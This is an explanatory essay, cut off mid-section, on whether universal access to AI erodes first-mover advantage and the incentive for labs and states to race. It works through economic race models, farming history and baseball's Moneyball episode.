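# Does universal access to AI erase the advantage of being first, and does that weaken the incentive to race?

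## What it means for everyone to have the same tool

An AI race is a competition between companies or countries to be the first to build or deploy more capable artificial intelligence. People who work on AI safety worry about such races because checking a system for dangerous faults takes time and money, and a developer that skips some of the checks may finish sooner. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that a company loses most by developing carefully when it has a lot to gain from being first. The paper also acknowledges that a company might not gain much from being first, which would make a race to the bottom on safety less likely, and it describes itself as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios.

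AI tools spread fast, which is a reason to doubt that being first is an advantage. Two competing law firms can rent the same model on the same day, and once both have it, having it puts neither ahead of the other. If the same is true of governments and the companies that build the models, they have much less reason to hurry. But it may not be, and explaining why requires distinguishing between several things that people tend to call "advantage".

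### The vocabulary of a race

A *race*, in the sense that matters for safety, is a contest that rewards being earlier than one's rivals and in which going faster can mean taking less care. For example, two laboratories might both want to release a coding model by autumn, and one of them drops the last month of testing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models this as a two-player game. An unsafe move gives the player a larger immediate reward and carries them further along the track, but it raises the chance of a setback after winning or tying. Askell and colleagues point out that AI development may instead be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and no particular invention decides the winner.

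A company has a *first-mover advantage* when being first gains it something that later arrivals cannot get by copying. For example, a firm has one if it signs up hospitals for a records system that takes years to replace. In the encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* (2010), the management scholar Marvin Lieberman argues that the advantage can last only if the market meets at least one of four conditions. The pioneer can keep its technology to itself through patents or secrecy. It can grab scarce resources before anyone else does. Its customers may find it expensive to switch. Or the product may grow more useful as more people use it, as a messaging service does. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, noted that coming late also has benefits, because followers can free-ride on the pioneer's investments and wait until the uncertainty about the technology and the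 market has cleared up.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology or method from its first users to everyone else. In the classic case, hybrid maize in Iowa, a few farmers tried it first, most of the others soon took it up, and the stragglers followed. A *lead* is the time between one competitor reaching a capability and another matching it. If a lab releases a model in January and a rival matches it in May, the lead is four months. Published comparisons often give test scores instead. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) put the top American model, from Anthropic, 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competition in March 2026. That gap is small, but we can't work out the lead in months from it.

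The *prize* is what the winner gets beyond what the others get. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that each keep a business if no catastrophe happens. One of them also wins a prize worth three times the value of that business, so it ends up with four times what a loser has. For governments the prize is harder to define. In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn argues that better AI first has to produce a specific competitive advantage, and that a government then needs a plan for turning that advantage into profit or military victory against an adversary who is trying to stop it.

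Some prizes are *rank-based rewards*, which depend on being ahead of others, however small the margin. A sprinter who wins by a hundredth of a second gets the same gold medal as one who wins by a full second. Lazear and Rosen, in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied employers who pay workers by their rank in the organization rather than by how much they produce.

### Two firms and one tool

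Firms A and B make the same machine part. Customers buy 200 parts a day, 100 from each firm. Each part costs $12 to make and sells for $13. A new tool makes a firm 20% more productive, so that $1,200 pays for 120 parts instead of 100 and each part costs $10, ignoring the cost of the tool itself. Suppose A buys the tool first and keeps its price at $13, earning $3 a part instead of $1. Suppose also that once both firms have the tool, competition pushes the price down to $11, so each earns $1 a part again.

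| | A's cost per part | B's cost per part | Price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit | Customers' daily bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has the tool | $12 | $12 | $13 | $100 | $100 | $2,600 |
| Only A has it | $10 | $12 | $13 | $300 | $100 | $2,600 |
| Both have it | $10 | $10 | $11 | $100 | $100 | $2,200 |

Each firm now makes a part for $2 less than before, which is a lasting absolute gain. A's relative gain, the extra $200 a day, lasted only until B got the tool. Both firms now earn what they earned at the start, and their customers pay $400 a day less.

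B still had to buy the tool. If it had refused, A could have cut its price to $11, and B would have lost a dollar on every part it sold at that price. So each firm has a good reason to pay for a tool that makes neither richer once both have it.

If the firms compete only weakly and the price stays at $13, both earn $300 and customers gain nothing, though A is still no further ahead of B. The tie depends on both firms benefiting equally from the tool. If A has cleaner production data and becomes 30% more productive while B manages 20%, A keeps an edge even though both use identical software. A's data is an example of what economists call *complementary assets*, which are resources such as data, skilled staff, customers or capital that make a shared tool worth more to one owner than to another.

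The calculation changes again when the reward depends on rank. Suppose a single buyer gives the whole order to whichever firm is cheaper and tosses a coin if they tie. Without the tool, each firm has an even chance. If only A has it, A wins for certain, and once B has it too, the chances are even again. But both firms know that a further saving of one cent a part would now win the entire order.

Farming went through something close to what the table shows. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, a history of agricultural research, describes how farmers who adopted a better technique early earned a windfall because prices had not yet fallen. As others followed, output rose and prices dropped, and farmers who still had not adopted the technique saw their incomes shrink however hard they worked. The economist Willard Cochrane described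 this "treadmill" in 1958. In Teigen's economic model, from *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, new technology leaves fewer farms producing more at lower cost, with about the same profit per farm as before. The farmers who stayed took over the resources of those who gave up, so the spread of the technique did not put everybody back where they had started. For AI, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage* predicts an outcome much like the table's, with markets rising as a whole and no single company pulling ahead.

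### Users and developers

The two firms use a tool that somebody else makes, and being able to use it doesn't mean they could build the next one. Stanford HAI found that 88% of organizations were using AI, and estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, often through free tools. But it also found that the most capable systems, or *frontier models*, were increasingly concentrated among a small number of organizations.

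In the machine parts example, a developer might rent the tool to each firm for $50 a day. This would add 50 cents to the cost of every part and leave the firms level with each other, while the developer took in $100 a day. If a second developer then offered, for the same fee, a tool that cut the production cost from $10 to $9.50 a part, each firm would save $50 a day by switching. Both would switch, and the first developer would lose all its income. The firms would have no advantage over each other at any point, but the developers would still have a strong reason to compete. Evidence about users therefore does not automatically apply to developers.

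AI buyers and frontier labs can even have opposing interests. *Open-weight models* are AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and in 2026 the better ones became good enough for much paid programming work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call this an exciting time for people who buy AI output. They add that if such models stay close enough to the best closed ones at a fraction of the cost, AI models could become an interchangeable commodity, which would be disastrous for the frontier labs' profit margins. A lab in that position might decide that speed is no longer profitable, or it might hurry to build the next model that nobody else can yet match.

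### Three possible answers

Diffusion may calm the race by shrinking the prize. If rivals can copy a model within weeks, being first earns a company only a few weeks of extra income, and few companies would risk their reputation on an untested system for that. Gan models the extreme case, in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead. Each lab's research also makes every lab's AI more capable and more dangerous, so each lab has to take into account all the risk it adds. In the model, the labs slow down to the pace they would have chosen if a single rule bound them all.

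Diffusion may also intensify the race by bringing rivals closer together. Askell and colleagues expect companies in a perpetual race to have an especially strong incentive to speed up when the gap between them is small. They cite work by Breitmoser and colleagues showing that the larger the front-runner's lead, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. Diffusion may bring in new competitors as well. In Gan's baseline, each lab puts 11% of its computing power into making models more capable when there are two labs, and 50% when there are three, though this depends on how the model divides the danger among them. The extra effort may not change who is in front. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that all invest less in safety than they would like to and end up in about the same relative positions.

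The same event can reduce the reward for leading and bring rivals closer to the leader, but these are different effects. For example, a cheap copy of last year's best model might halve what the leader earns and put two more companies within reach of the lead.

The capability that matters most may never spread, because a developer can sell a product widely while withholding the research behind it or releasing it late. Gan acknowledges that a delayed release gives the publishing lab a head start for as long as the delay lasts, and that private research gives every lab a reason to speed up again. Askell and colleagues note that if progress became extremely rapid, the gaps between companies would probably widen, and a company far enough ahead could use its position to undermine the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a key issue among states is whether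 the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and that the mere worry that a rival might do so could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. Lohn is more doubtful in a report for CSET, expecting AI to be decisive in some uses but warning that one side's superiority may be "too small and fleeting" to be decisive in many.

### Four questions for every case

Baseball teams, chess players, investors and ordinary businesses have all gained a powerful tool that their competitors soon had too. To compare these cases, we can ask how long the lead lasted, whether the winner's extra gains disappeared, whether spending on the contest then fell, and whether competitors took more risks.

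Sometimes a new generation of technology ends a company's lead before imitation does. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* reports a 2016 study of European mobile operators in which the pioneers of second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

Whether the extra gains disappeared should be judged by profit, and market share is a poor substitute for it. The first firm in a market starts with all of the market, whether or not it ever makes money. VanderWerf and Mahon found in 1997 that studies using market share were far more likely to report an advantage to being first. Golder and Tellis found in 1993 that nearly half of market pioneers had failed and been overlooked by researchers, so samples of "pioneers" included many firms that had entered later. An argument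 based only on the famous early winners would make the same mistake of leaving out the pioneers that failed.

Whether firms keep spending on AI is a separate question from whether it still gives them an advantage, so vanished profits alone don't show that the race is over. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) models investment firms that choose whether to adopt AI. When fund managers care enough about their careers, the model reaches an equilibrium in which the adopters' combined edge over the market is zero but they keep upgrading, because any firm that stopped while its competitors continued would fall behind them.

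The danger from competition depends on whether firms can save time or money by leaving others to bear the harm. A firm can do this by skipping tests, but it can also compete by hiring better engineers, which harms nobody, so more spending does not by itself mean more danger. Weltagrarbericht finds that Cochrane's treadmill encouraged farmers to pass social and environmental costs on to others. Those costs are hard to calculate, and people usually left them out when assessing what the new technology had achieved.

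## What race models say when the prize shrinks or rivals draw level

A developer that skips safety tests saves time but puts everyone else at risk. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this tradeoff in a short mathematical model, which other researchers have since extended. The model is useful here because it treats the size of the prize and the gap between rivals separately, and wider access to AI can change both.

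### Two teams, one of them ahead

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, meaning its skill and resources, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its *score* is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended. If a team wins with a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

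A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 minds a rival's success as much as a disaster. Enmity can be purely financial. A company that would go bankrupt after losing has an enmity close to 1, and one that would keep most of its customers has a low enmity. Shrinking the prize therefore lowers e.

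Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and suppose the leader chooses safety level s. To win, the follower has to make up the whole capability gap by being less careful, so its safety level must be below s − gap. Its best winning choice is just under that figure, and since a winner's safety level is its chance of success, undercutting is worth about s − gap. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower undercuts if

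s − gap > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > gap/e.

The leader would like to be as safe as it can while still winning, because its own success depends on it. It therefore picks the highest level that the follower has no reason to undercut:

leader's safety level = the smaller of 1 and gap/e.

Armstrong and his colleagues state the same result, and Bova, Müller and Harack repeat it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model. For example, with a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the formula gives the leader a safety level of 0.5. If the leader chose 0.7 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5, which is worth more to it than the 0.42 it would get from losing. When the leader chooses 0.5, winning and losing are both worth 0.3 to the follower, so it gains nothing by overtaking.

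| Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The gap is the same in every row, so the whole improvement comes from the smaller prize. But when a tool spreads to everyone, the gap usually shrinks too. If diffusion halves both the gap and the enmity in the middle row, the ratio of gap to enmity is still 0.5 and the danger doesn't change. If the gap falls to 0.05 while enmity falls only to 0.3, the chance of disaster rises to 83%. If both fall to 0.1, the danger disappears. So when rivals start copying each other faster, we can't tell whether the race has become safer unless we know whether the gap or the enmity is shrinking faster.

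Bova and his co-authors study a way to shrink the prize without narrowing the gap between the leader and the follower. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose that enmity is 1, that every firm pledges three quarters of the prize, and that each values a donated dollar half as much as one it keeps. Their formula then gives an effective enmity of 0.4. With a gap of 0.2, this raises the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.5. Armstrong and his colleagues suggest sharing technologies or discoveries to build trust between teams and so reduce enmity. But sharing a technology can also close the gap, which lowers safety in their formula.

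When the gap is zero, the formula puts the leader's safety level at zero for any positive enmity, so two level teams would abandon all precautions over a trivial prize. This happens because being even slightly less cautious than a rival guarantees a win, so each team keeps undercutting the other until neither takes any precautions. Real developers can't be so sure what skipping a test will gain them, so a fall in safety as the gap narrows is more believable than a fall to zero.

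### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and his colleagues draw each team's capability at random between zero and a maximum, μ (mu). When μ is large, capability matters far more than cutting corners. They work out the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone, for three levels of knowledge: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or all teams know everyone's.

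Putting an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows anything | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When teams know one another's capabilities as well, a strong leader also takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. That makes full information the most dangerous case here, though it can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

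Adding teams makes the race more dangerous partly by reducing the leader's average advantage. When μ is 2, the average gap between the top two teams falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

If every team had the same tool and differed in nothing else, the range of capabilities, μ, would shrink towards zero. When μ is close to zero, the only equilibrium in all three cases is for every team to take no precautions. In this model, then, universal access without a matching fall in the prize is close to the worst thing that could happen.

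### What a month's delay is worth to a lab

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins, whereas in Gan's, arriving earlier only improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. Gan's model has labs divide their computing power between research that makes AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. He fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each lab choose how much to put into capability research. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

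His main case sets contest sensitivity, κ (kappa), at 0.075 a month. A one-year head start then multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up, and in Gan's main case this lowers the total danger. He asks how large the reduction must be before a lab accepts one more month of delay, and calls the answer a hurdle. For a racing lab it is

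Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs. The monthly discount rate, r, is how much less a payoff is worth to a lab if it comes a month later. π is the prize's share of the labs' combined payoff if there is no catastrophe.

The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains by arriving a month sooner with the danger this adds. The lab gains r from being paid earlier and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning the prize. Its extra speed makes only its own AI more dangerous, so the industry's total danger rises by one Nth of what it would if all the labs sped up together. Setting the gain equal to this added danger and multiplying by N gives the hurdle. If one rule moved all the labs together, no lab's odds would change and the full increase in danger would count, so the hurdle would be r alone.

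Suppose three labs are racing, with a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize share of one half. Each lab would accept a month's delay only if it cut cumulative hazard, the monthly danger added up over the whole period, by enough to clear a racing hurdle of 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If the same labs acted together under a common rule, the hurdle would be 0.25%, about a thirtieth as high.

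| Gan's scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest sensitivity halved | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest sensitivity doubled | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, and chose κ to produce that split. None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger, and the exercise can't be used to measure how strong the contest between real labs is. It does show how the parts of the model fit together, and some of those relationships hold when the inputs change. When Gan starts from a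 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, which is still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule.

The hurdle depends on contest sensitivity (κ) and the prize share only through their product, so halving the prize share gives the same 49% as halving κ. If the prize share halves but each month of head start counts for twice as much, the hurdle doesn't change.

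Diffusion plausibly shrinks the prize, but its effect on κ is harder to guess. Customers who can't tell two models apart have no reason to prefer the one released earlier, which would lower κ. But customers who always switch to the top-ranked model would reward even a one-week lead.

In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12% if speed stops affecting the prize, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. But labs also race because each bears only part of the danger it adds. If Gan removes that reason first, ending the contest accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The average share across the two orders is 65%, and it drops to 44% when he starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe. Taking away the advantage of being first would slow these labs a great deal, but the size of the benefit depends on how dangerous the technology is and on what else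 has changed.

### Nobody is ahead and everyone races

In Gan's race, no lab is ever ahead. All three finish after 18 months, each with a one-in-three chance of the prize, and their chances would be the same if they had all taken 69 months. Hurrying gives no lab an advantage over the others, but a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Gaining a month on a rival can even be worth more when the rival is close. In Gan's contest formula, an extra month raises a lab's chance of winning the prize from 50% to 51.9% if the two labs are level. That is about four times the gain for a lab already three years ahead, whose chance rises from 93.7% to 94.1%.

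A small observed lead is therefore poor evidence that the incentive to race is weak. Two labs might well release similar models at similar times whether neither cared about coming first or both were racing as hard as they could. Stanford HAI put the best American model 2.7% ahead of its Chinese competition, which is consistent with either case. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what a lab would gain from releasing a month earlier, for example by looking at how much revenue shifts when a new model takes the top spot.

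Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Racing to Ruin* with a different kind of race. Two firms push a technology forward until each decides to stop for good. Pushing it further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the technology ends up between two limits. The lower limit is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress. The upper limit is the point at which a firm would stop if it were level with its rival and wrongly believed the rival was about to stop. The gain from breaking a tie therefore sets the upper limit.

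In one example, the firms divide a market according to whose technology is better. With one illustrative set of parameters, both limits are at about 1.0 on the technology scale if the market splits evenly whatever the firms do. If a lead of one unit would instead win a firm 73% of the market, the limits rise to about 1.9 and 3.5. Both firms may still stop at the same point and share the market equally, but they will have taken the technology much further into danger.

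### More competitors, or richer ones

Cheaper tools may also let new companies join the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so development is faster and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe.

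In Gan's scenarios, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 75% for three and 81% for four. But individual labs do not always race harder when others join. When Gan assumes that each new lab adds its own danger, the part of the hurdle that comes from competition peaks at three labs and then falls, although total danger still rises in the cases he calculates.

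More rivals do not always make a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in an earlier model of reckless competition, concludes that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In Armstrong's model, extra teams can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because a weak team that takes chances is unlikely to beat many others.

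Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also identify a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in a University of Chicago account of the paper (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well join and hope to win.

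Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer in a market below that size, because firms can invest in safety as well as speed, but they add to the danger in a more crowded one. A shared tool that made every lab's researchers more productive would probably have much the same effect, so it could make AGI safer in an industry of two or three labs and more dangerous in an industry of ten.

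UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, they slow down only partly. When one of the three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the other two reduce the share of their computing power devoted to such research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

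When one lab slows slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, the other two also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins, and they speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth exactly three times that business. A smaller prize makes it easier for each lab to slow down, but it can also make the others less likely to do the same.

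### When rivals can respond to each other

In Armstrong's model, teams choose once, and in Gan's, labs pick one research share and keep to it, but real developers can change speed after seeing what a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this throughout the race. Safety research advances in the background at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that limit, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. *Racing* means developing at full speed, and *pacing* means staying at the limit.

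Two rates describe the rivalry. A firm's profit grows at rate α (alpha) with its own progress and shrinks at rate β (beta) with its rival's. The outcome then depends on how dangerous it is to race:

| Danger from racing | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no lasting restraint |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, while racing by both no longer holds |

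With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research moving at half speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the danger is 0.9, in the middle range, and a firm with a small lead is considering slowing down to the safety line. If its rival will do the same after catching up, both are safe from then on. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing at once, so the leader keeps racing. The two cases differ only in what the leader expects its rival to do.

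The lower cutoff depends on α − β, which is how fast profits grow when both firms advance together. If competition passes most of the gains to customers, as it did with the two makers of machine parts, this difference is small. The firms can then sustain restraint at lower levels of danger, because they lose little by holding back together. The upper cutoff depends on α alone. As long as a firm still profits from pulling ahead, racing remains possible up to the same level of danger as before. So if diffusion removes only the joint gains from progress, it makes restraint easier to sustain but doesn't make a race impossible. To rule out a race at a given level of danger, diffusion would have to reduce what a firm earns from its own progress.

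*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* also gives a more hopeful picture of close rivals than Armstrong's model does. When the firms settle into pacing, a firm that is behind races until it draws level. Unless safety research is too far behind, the leader eventually waits for it, and they then advance together. In Armstrong's model, the last precautions disappear when teams are tied, because a team can take fewer precautions than its rival and win before the rival can respond. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the rival sees the move and starts racing too.

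Whether this truce holds can depend on how soon each firm sees what the other has built. Labs have models in-house that they have not released, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a capability and deploying it. A firm that secretly breaks the truce can then race for the whole delay before its rival finds out. If safety research moves at half speed and the delay is six months, the cheating firm gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the danger is high enough, the firms pace however long the delay, and if it is low enough, they never do. In between, they pace only if the delay is below a critical length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as the research group METR, could shorten the delay.

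*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that may each be slow to notice that the other has stopped. If they find out too slowly, both can end up racing forever, and disaster is then certain. The same happens if each firm is too suspicious that the other is a fanatic that will never stop. But faster news can also tempt a firm to wait until it sees its rival stop, when it would otherwise have stopped first. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

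Timing probably explains why these papers seem to contradict Armstrong and his colleagues, who find that information makes races more dangerous. Knowing that a rival is close harms a team that must choose once but helps a firm that can respond to each of the rival's moves.

The papers also disagree about whether fear of disaster slows anyone down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a high enough danger ends the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of the catastrophe has no deterrent effect, because the same risk appears in every competitor's payoff and cancels out of each one's decision about when to deploy. Fear can restrain a firm only if holding back makes that firm safer. A leader that pauses in Fudenberg and Koh's model gains some safety, at least for a while, but a developer gains almost no safety by pausing if it expects a rival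 to deploy an equally dangerous system next week.

### Publishing everything

The hurdle also explains why Gan's labs slow to the pace of the common rule when they all publish their capability findings at once. No lab can get ahead, so the term containing κ vanishes. Each lab also takes into account all the danger it adds, so Nr becomes r. Capability research drops to 0.06% of computing power, compared with 0.33% if the labs kept their findings private and the prize stopped depending on speed.

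Real releases fall short of this. A lab can get ahead again by delaying releases and keeping research private. With Gan's main value of κ, a six-month delay would improve the publishing lab's odds against a rival by 57%. Foreign rivals can also read whatever the labs publish, a complication that Gan points out but leaves out of his model.

Nick Bostrom, one of Armstrong's co-authors, expects openness to have nearly the opposite effect. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he argues that openness about code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could make the competition closer around the time when advanced AI arrives. The closer the competitors are, the less likely a developer is to win while using a safety method that takes extra time or limits performance.

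Gan and Bostrom both describe rivals drawing level, but they reach different conclusions about what happens next. In Gan's ideal case, the labs are level and must stay level because anything one of them learns reaches the others at once, so none can gain by hurrying. Bostrom's developers are close together, but one of them can still finish first. He points out that copying an idea takes time and effort even when its originator publishes it freely, so the originator may still have a short monopoly. In terms of Armstrong's formula, Bostrom describes a small gap with the prize still in place. The formula doesn't apply to Gan's case, because openness there removes the possibility of undercutting.

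Bostrom's assumptions are closer to how companies release AI today. Gan offers complete publication only as a benchmark, but it is useful for judging partial measures. A policy that speeds up copying without stopping labs from getting ahead moves rivals closer together and may leave much of the prize intact. But Bostrom also allows that a general rule that made it harder to profit from new ideas could reduce research spending and so slow AI development.

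*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) presents a theory of when AI developers open their models, assuming that they care about their position relative to their best competitor. A developer that opens its model gains outside contributions, such as bug fixes, and a reputation that helps it recruit. Its competitors also gain, because they can study the model and build on it. The developer opens the model only if its own gain is at least as large as the resulting improvement in its best competitor's position.

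Suppose openness would move a developer forward by 3 points and its closest competitor by 5. The developer stays closed. A developer far behind might also gain 3 points from openness but help the leader by only 1, which would narrow the gap by 2. Laggards therefore have more reason to publish than leaders do. Full publication depends most on the leaders' findings, which competition gives them the strongest reason to withhold.

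## Baseball after every team hired statisticians

Performance and salary records are public for almost every professional baseball player, so researchers can check what happened when one club's advantage spread to the others. In the early 2000s, the Oakland Athletics used statistics to find good players whom other clubs undervalued. The New Republic's *Who's On First* notes that Oakland ranked twelfth in payroll every year from 2000 to 2002, but second in wins in 2000 and 2001 and first in 2002. These rankings are for the American League, which then had 14 clubs. In 2003 the journalist Michael Lewis described the methods of Oakland's general manager, Billy Beane, in his bestseller *Moneyball*, which any rival could buy.

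### A cheap way to buy wins

A batter can reach base by hitting the ball or by earning a *walk*, which means letting four bad pitches go by. Batting average, the traditional measure, ignores walks. *On-base percentage*, roughly the share of a batter's turns that end with him safely on base, includes them. *Slugging percentage* measures power by counting the bases a batter gains from hits, so a home run is worth four singles. Baumer and Zimbalist (2014), in *Quantifying Market Inefficiencies in the Baseball Players' Market*, explain that a walk also gives the team another batter in the inning and tires the pitcher. On-base percentage therefore tracks winning more closely than batting average does. Lewis claimed that clubs had not noticed this and paid too little for players who reached base often.

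Suppose ten extra runs over a season bring one extra win. Clubs pay $500,000 for each run they expect from a power hitter but only $200,000 for each run they expect from a player who walks a lot.

| | Price of a run | Spending | Extra runs | Extra wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich club buys power | $500,000 | $40 million | 80 | 8 |
| Poor club buys walks | $200,000 | $16 million | 80 | 8 |
| Poor club buys walks after rivals bid up the price | $500,000 | $16 million | 32 | 3.2 |

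The poor club wins as many games as the rich one with 40% of its budget until other clubs start looking for the same players. Once every club knows the method, the one with more money wins more games again.

### How fast the price corrected

Hakes and Sauer (2006), in *An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis*, tested Lewis's claim on data from 1999 to 2004. They estimated how much on-base and slugging percentage each contributed to a team's wins and to a player's salary. Through 2003, clubs paid less for on-base skill than its effect on winning justified. In 2004, the year after the book came out, the underpayment disappeared. *A New Test of the Moneyball Hypothesis* calls that speed surprising and asks whether Hakes and Sauer's test was misdirected.

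A single raises both on-base and slugging percentage, so their effects are hard to separate. In *The Moneyball Anomaly and Payroll Efficiency*, Hakes and Sauer therefore split batting into three skills: "eye" (how often a batter walks or gets hit by a pitch), "bat" (batting average) and "power" (bases per hit). They also extended the data to 1986 through 2006. Pay for eye jumped in 2004 but fell back to its 2003 level by 2006.

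Baumer and Zimbalist extended the analysis of the same three skills to 2012, using better records of players' contracts. For each skill, they estimated how much a 1% improvement raised a player's salary and a team's runs, then divided the first figure by the second. A higher ratio means clubs paid more for the runs a skill produced.

| Pay relative to runs | 1985–97 | 1998–2002 | 2003–07 | 2008–12 |
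|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.51 | 0.48 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Power | 0.94 | 1.52 | 1.27 | 0.95 |
| Bat | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Just before *Moneyball* was published, clubs paid about three times as much for runs from power as for runs from walks. By 2008–12 they paid only 15% more for power. An average free-agent outfielder who walked in one more of every hundred plate appearances would have earned about $36,000 extra in 2000 and $125,000 extra in 2010. Part of that increase came from higher salaries overall, but the premium also roughly doubled as a share of salary, from 1.5% to 2.8%.

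The estimated rise in pay for eye after 2002 is about twice its standard error, so it is fairly believable, but the later drop is smaller than its standard error and could easily be chance. Baumer and Zimbalist think the correction was mostly gradual. Pay for eye had begun to climb in 2002, before the book came out, and they treat the 2004 spike as a blip in a change that took decades. If clubs did overpay for walks for a while, a general manager who ignored the fashion would briefly have done better than those who followed it.

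### Whether clubs had underpaid at all

Congdon-Hohman and Lanning (2017) explain in *Beyond Moneyball* that a club can set a player's salary alone for his first three years, subject to a minimum, and that arbitration decides it for the next three. After that, he can become a *free agent* and sign with any club. Young players can earn less than they are worth whatever they are good at, so free agents' salaries are a better test of how the market values a skill.

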